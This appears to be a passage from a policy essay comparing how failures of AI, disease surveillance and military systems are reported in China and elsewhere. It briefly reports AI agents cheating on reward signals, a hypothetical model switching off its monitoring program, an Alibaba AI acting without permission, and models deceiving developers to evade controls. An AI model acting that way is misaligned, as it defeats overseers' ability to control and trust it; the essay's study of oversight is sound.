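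Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Choosing the best of 27 raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If luck typically moves a score up or down by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), the luckiest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

Government tests in democracies have the same weakness. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars passed, and regulators believed for years that they were clean. Meta and Volkswagen acted because they wanted to sell a product, as Chinese AI companies do, not because they feared a dictator.

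The cases differ in how easily outsiders can expose the problem. Anyone could download Llama 4 and compare it with the version on the leaderboard, and American university researchers helped uncover Volkswagen's fraud by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Outsiders can run similar tests on Chinese open-weight models. But the Cyberspace Administration of China announces how many services have passed without giving their scores, so outsiders cannot compare those scores with their own results. The political part of the test is also risky for people in China to criticise. A researcher in Shanghai could probably publish a paper showing that approved chatbots leak private data, but a paper showing that they give false accounts of Tiananmen would be an attack on the policy that the test enforces.

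## Reports of failure from laboratories and the armed forces

China's licensing tests look for risks that the government has already listed. A new danger can be added to the list only after someone notices it, perhaps an engineer who sees a model do something odd or an officer whose equipment fails in a trial. That person may have reasons to keep quiet. There is little direct evidence of how often people withhold such warnings about AI in any country, and China's best-documented case of a stalled warning concerns a virus rather than AI.

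### Early warnings in Wuhan

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, which slow reporting had made worse, China built an online system through which hospitals report infectious diseases directly to its national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lv, Luo and Duckett, in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, describe this as an attempt to centralise early reporting. The system cost 730 million yuan and by 2014 covered 98 percent of health facilities at county level and above, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. In 2019, more than 8,200 officials took part in a drill to deal with an imaginary infected traveller, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by the NZ Herald.

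In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began seeing clusters of patients with unexplained pneumonia. Hospitals should have reported them automatically, but instead deferred to local health officials, who withheld information out of "a political aversion to sharing bad news", as the *New York Times* put it. The political scientist Dali Yang recounts in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026) that the head of the national CDC first learned of the outbreak on 30 December, from social media. The authorities investigated or punished doctors who had passed on warnings. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the CDC, told the *South China Morning Post* that as far as she knew, nobody had used the reporting system that month.

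But fear was only part of the problem, because a good deal of information did get through. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that test results from several laboratories pointed to a new virus in December and reached the disease control system, but led to no response that could have prepared the public. According to Dali Yang, officials and experts gave too much weight to the theory that people were catching the virus from animals at a market, and too little to the possibility that it spread between people. The China scholar Michael Swaine adds that the first expert teams from Beijing failed to see how serious the outbreak was, although the central government then generally followed its emergency procedures well.

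Doctors also had non-political reasons for not reporting cases. China set up a separate procedure for pneumonia of unknown cause in 2004, and *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* cites an evaluation that found hospitals were underusing it as early as 2007. In a 2015 assessment of 43 health facilities, staff were willing to report cases, but many knew little about the procedure or misunderstood it. A committee of experts normally had to approve each report. During an outbreak of bird flu in 2013, the authorities let doctors skip the committee, and 1,118 reports came in within five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. The outbreak must account for some of the increase, but the committee had probably been holding back many reports too. The authorities soon brought the committee back because the laboratories and investigators couldn't cope.

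People outside Wuhan, who did not answer to the city's government, helped to correct the mistake. Experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen recognised fairly early that the virus might spread between people. Visiting epidemiologists from Hong Kong and Taiwan asked pointed questions in mid-January, and Thailand and Japan found cases among travellers.

China has since changed its laws. Its infectious disease law, revised in 2025, protects people who report outbreaks and lets the government take the strictest measures before anyone has identified the cause. A second law forbids officials to conceal or delay reports. Since February 2026, China has also offered rewards to whoever first reports a major outbreak. Dali Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better, but warns that the laws don't remove the career risks of speaking candidly in the first, uncertain days. *How should the law respond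 to emerging infectious diseases* is less critical of China's response in 2019, and argues that even the most advanced warning systems can be late.

### From hospitals to AI laboratories

This evidence is about disease reporting, and applying it to AI takes some inference. The closest parallel is a model that a company has built but not released. Only its staff can see what the model does, just as only Wuhan's doctors could see the first patients. The early signs may be just as ambiguous. An engineer who finds that a model has switched off a monitoring program may not know whether the cause is a software bug or something much worse, and may prefer to wait for more evidence before alarming anyone.

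An AI company has two advantages over a hospital system. Its engineers can run the model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour, and they often work only a step or two from the people who decide on its release. If each superior passes on a worrying report 80 percent of the time, the report reaches the people who decide 80 percent of the time when there is one superior in between, but only 41 percent when there are four (0.8⁴). Ministries and armies usually have more levels than start-ups.

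A second channel helps. If the engineer can also write to an outside regulator, who has an even chance of reading and believing the letter, the warning gets through about 70 percent of the time despite the four superiors. China's new disease surveillance follows this logic by combining hospital reports with laboratory results, public tip-offs and data on online drug sales. The calculation assumes that the two channels fail independently. If the regulator waits for a hint from the same superiors before acting, the second channel adds little.

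### What the companies publish

Chinese AI companies publish much less than the leading American ones about what their models could do if misused. Citing one anonymous source, Chow reported in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* that DeepSeek had tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek didn't publish the results or answer the newspaper's questions. It has been more open about ordinary safety. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it admitted that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, and rated the model's own safety, without added filters, as moderate.

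The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. The table shows some of the results from its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Country | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Published safety framework | Published whistleblower policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
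| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | B− | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C+ | B− | Yes | No |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | Yes | No |
| xAI | United States | D− | D | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | China | F | D | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | D | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D− | No | No |
| Mistral | France | F | D− | No | No |

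The Chinese companies do badly, but Mistral, which operates in a democracy, gets the same grades as DeepSeek in both subjects, and Elon Musk's xAI shares information no better than Z.ai or Alibaba. These two cases are hard to explain if political fear is the main reason companies say little. The top three companies are also large or very well funded, have marketed themselves partly on safety, and face more questions from American and British officials. Nine companies are too few to separate these causes.

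The index also rewards public disclosure, so a company that reported everything privately to a ministry would still get a low grade. The institute says a fair comparison is difficult because American companies tend to make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies respond to regulations and official standards, including drafts.

Z.ai signed the commitments that governments and AI companies agreed on in Seoul in 2024, which include publishing a safety framework, but it hadn't published one when the institute collected its evidence. DeepSeek didn't sign them, though it is one of 22 companies that have pledged in China to uphold safety commitments, according to an item in the news feed of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2026, staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a joint framework for managing the risks of open-weight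 models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). A framework describes how a company should look for dangers, so it can't replace publishing what the company finds.

### Bad news from Chinese institutes

Research institutes in China are more forthcoming than the companies. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 and published test results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for which Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later report in the series, found that AI agents continued to cheat on their reward signals and reuse unsafe tools at rates the researchers considered too high to ignore. Written safety reminders gave the agents only superficial protection. Removing dishonest examples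 from the training data made models slightly more honest.

Concordia AI also tests models regularly and publishes the trends. The headlines of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, include unfavorable findings. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

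State-affiliated testers also publish bad news. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and put nine at medium risk and two at high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that another evaluation by a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In February 2026 CAICT widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, which are not named among the 31 risks in the licensing standard.

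These reports are direct evidence about AI, and they suggest that some people in China are willing to say a Chinese model is dangerous. But an institute has less to lose than a developer, because most of the failures it describes are in other people's products. The test of candour is whether a company reports its own failures. In one example, the experts who graded the companies knew of an incident in which Alibaba's AI had acted as an agent without permission, and they credited the company with having "properly addressed it".

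### American incident reports

Anthropic and OpenAI report failures regularly. OpenAI's reports, the latest in the index from February 2026, describe the state-backed groups and influence campaigns it caught using its models, their tactics, and how many accounts it closed. In November 2025, Anthropic published a similar report on a spying campaign that an AI had largely carried out. In April 2026, the company reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including in almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them for as little as $50.

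Publishing some of these reports takes less courage than it seems to. In a report on misuse, a customer did wrong and the company caught him. A report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is. One of the experts accused companies of "safety-washing", or presenting their products as safer than rivals' when the difference is marginal for the largest risks. Disclosures about a model deceiving or disobeying its makers are more telling, and the experts credited Anthropic with solid tests for this.

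American companies also withhold information. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It completed some outside testing of its latest model only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Meta enforces an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging it. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the experts found that the treatment of whistleblowers didn't match company policy. Several American companies share information about threats with one another through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the forum said the sharing was working, but it didn't say which companies had shared what.

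### Silence and ignorance

If Chow's source is right, DeepSeek's managers know whether their models can copy themselves, and only outsiders don't. The communist governments in Dimitrov's archives likewise discussed their problems frankly in secret. When a company publishes nothing whether its results are good or bad, outsiders can't infer the results from its silence. The F grades for risk assessment therefore don't show that Chinese engineers are unaware of what their models can do.

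Secrecy still does damage. If DeepSeek found that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive and didn't publish the finding, Alibaba could repeat the mistake, and no outsider could tell DeepSeek if its test was faulty. The harm is greater when a company releases the model's weights, because thousands of strangers then run the model without knowing the dangers the company found. But this is a failure to share information, and it can hurt American developers as easily as Chinese ones. The dictator's dilemma would require DeepSeek's own managers or the Chinese government to be misinformed because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth. There is no published evidence of that in a Chinese AI company.

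Some companies may simply never have run the tests. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that regulators mainly care about content. A company in that position has little reason to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Several people the Asia Society spoke to blamed American chip restrictions for leaving too little computing power for safety tests. That is plausible, but Chinese companies have a reason to say it because they want the restrictions lifted.

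Regulators may be shifting their attention. In September 2026 Concordia's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had warned about the risks of losing control of AI and of combining AI with biology. In February 2025 China also launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes, although little had been publicly reported about it when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined it that June.

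### Duties to report an incident

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice have between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity, and must keep the records for at least five years.

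The American definition is narrow. Four kinds of event count as critical:

- a theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

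If thieves copied a model and nobody got hurt, the theft would not meet the first condition. Most near misses fall outside the definition for the same reason, although other companies could learn from them without anyone getting hurt. The last kind of event is the exception because it doesn't require a victim. Reporting it also depends most on the honesty of staff, who have to decide whether a model deceived them or merely made a mistake.

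China has no equivalent for advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the risks of advanced AI or specifies how to assess them. According to Concordia's newsletter, the AI article added to China's Cybersecurity Law supports risk monitoring in general terms but creates no new obligations for developers.

Other Chinese rules do require reports. Under the interim measures on generative AI, a company that discovers its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Since November 2025, companies have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. These rules cover the failures the government worries about most, which are forbidden speech, leaks, attacks and breakdowns. A model that deceived its testers in a laboratory,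 without leaking data or interrupting a service, wouldn't obviously fall under either set of rules.

### Whistleblowers, researchers and journalists

None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a whistleblower policy. The experts knew of no complaints of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, but disagreed about how to interpret that. It could mean that the companies treat critics well or that nobody dares to complain. The experts did cite Alibaba's retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

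In the United States, SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks, and the complaints about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are public because people were able to make them. An index that counts known scandals will therefore tend to make an open country look worse than a closed one.

The protection for people who report outbreaks shows that Beijing can write such a rule when it wants the information. It could do the same for AI by granting immunity to engineers who report a dangerous model in good faith and rewarding the first to do so. Engineers might not trust the rule, however. Doctors had a direct line to the national CDC in 2019, and it did not ensure that the outbreak was reported promptly.

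Outside researchers in China can publish technical failures, and the authorities sometimes act on them. In early 2026 the AI agent OpenClaw, which people install to carry out tasks on their own computers, became popular there. CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability in it along with a fix, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool to check its security. AI Safety in China reports that cybersecurity authorities, state media and senior officials all responded. Developers need this kind of feedback, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone was afraid to give it. But OpenClaw wasn't a state project, and its flaws didn't embarrass any officials.

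The rules on security flaws restrict publication more. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, or share an unpublished one with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

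Chinese journalists can also report some failures. The Chinese magazine Caixin published its investigation of the Wuhan laboratories in February 2020, but that was two months after the doctors' warnings, when the outbreak was no longer a secret. A Chinese reporter could probably write today that a chatbot gives bad medical advice. It would be much riskier to write that a police system had identified the wrong people, and riskier still that a weapon doesn't work.

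### Complaints in Chinese military journals

Even so, Chinese officers and engineers do write about weaknesses in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of them, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The others came from ministries or companies, or gave no affiliation.

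Their complaints about data are practical. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy write that the forces still record some data on paper and seldom digitise it, which introduces errors and keeps other units from using it. The services also have trouble sharing data with each other. China hasn't fought a war for over four decades, so it has hardly any combat data for training weapons. Some of its data comes from exercises that lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Several authors doubt that even data from real battles would help much, since it's hard to label correctly when the enemy is trying to deceive you.

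They also complain that the PLA lacks common standards for testing AI weapons, that trials are expensive, and that nobody can test a weapon in every situation it might face. Some authors want manufacturers, network suppliers and users all to test their own parts before connecting them. One group, from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, calls Chinese military AI "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an exaggeration.

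An easy exercise can produce very misleading results even if nobody lies. Suppose an air defence system recognises 95 percent of attacking drones in an exercise where they arrive at a known time from a known direction, but only 60 percent when the attackers use decoys and choose their own moment. If five drones attack, the exercise suggests a 77 percent chance of recognising all of them (0.95⁵), but the real chance is 8 percent (0.6⁵). Commanders may script an exercise because it is safer and cheaper, or because they want to look good, and the report would give the same number in either case.

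According to Bresnick's summary, the articles contain complaints about unrealistic exercises, but not about units faking the results. They are direct evidence that people in and around the PLA see problems with data and testing for AI, but not that fear or false reporting caused those problems. A country without recent wars would lack combat data under any government. Bresnick notes that the American armed forces seem to have similar trouble managing data and building AI they can trust.

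The articles may also give a distorted picture. Bresnick warns that authors censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications, so the worst problems could be missing. To allow for this, he counts a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA is weak in it. This is sensible, but it also counts authors who just want further progress. Some authors have a reason to exaggerate weaknesses. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance writes that Chinese sensors are well below the best foreign ones, and recommends government funding for companies that develop materials for better ones. American experts often warn that the United States is falling behind China, and specialists in either country can strengthen their case for a larger budget by saying that the other side is ahead.

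The PLA has continued to buy AI despite these problems. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The PLA sought AI for decision support, better sensors and merging data from different sources, among many other uses. The requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether the products it received work.

### Corruption and false reports in the PLA

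Recent procurement scandals in China suggest that some reports of military failure don't reach the leadership. In July 2023 the department that buys the People's Liberation Army's equipment asked the public to report corruption in its purchases going back to October 2017. General Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, lost his post as defence minister three months later, and the Communist Party expelled him in 2024 for taking and giving bribes. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that, according to American intelligence, some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and some silos had lids that didn't open properly.

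If that is true, either someone certified those missiles and silos as fit for use or nobody inspected them. But the intelligence remains secret, American agencies can be wrong about a rival's forces, and bribery in procurement doesn't always mean that the goods are faulty. The scandals also concern missiles and contracts in general, so concluding that the PLA's AI systems have falsified test reports requires assuming that suppliers and inspectors behave the same way with software. That is a reasonable suspicion, since a commander can spot a stuck silo lid more easily than a recognition program that fails in fog, but it isn't evidence about any particular system.

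The PLA tries to correct false reports in several ways. Its 2023 appeal let people bypass officers who might be implicated, just as the new outbreak hotlines let people bypass a hospital. It also keeps a permanent opposing force at Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia, to try to beat visiting units in exercises. In a 2014 series, the opposing force won six of seven exercises. A commander can't easily falsely claim victory when the other side has an interest in saying that he lost. Anti-corruption campaigns may be less helpful, because an officer who has seen generals disappear may become more wary of admitting that his own project has failed.

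Bad reports can also do less harm in an army that lets junior officers question them. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from using decision-support AI well. An officer who notices that the software's advice rests on an inflated readiness report needs the authority to disregard that advice, or at least someone to report the problem to.

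False reports are common in the American army too. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes how officers routinely certify training that their soldiers haven't done, largely because the army demands more of it than anyone has time for. The officers were trying to satisfy superiors who preferred a completed form to an honest one. But Wong and Gerras could publish this under their own names while working for the army.

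Some military AI is easier to check than a unit's readiness. A test team can run a recognition program on recorded images, count its mistakes automatically and repeat the test. The result is trustworthy if the recordings come from demanding trials and the supplier has never seen them. The writers Bresnick cites propose standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, which would help. The datasets would have to be kept from manufacturers, who could otherwise train their missiles for the test, as a chatbot company can train for the regulator's questions.
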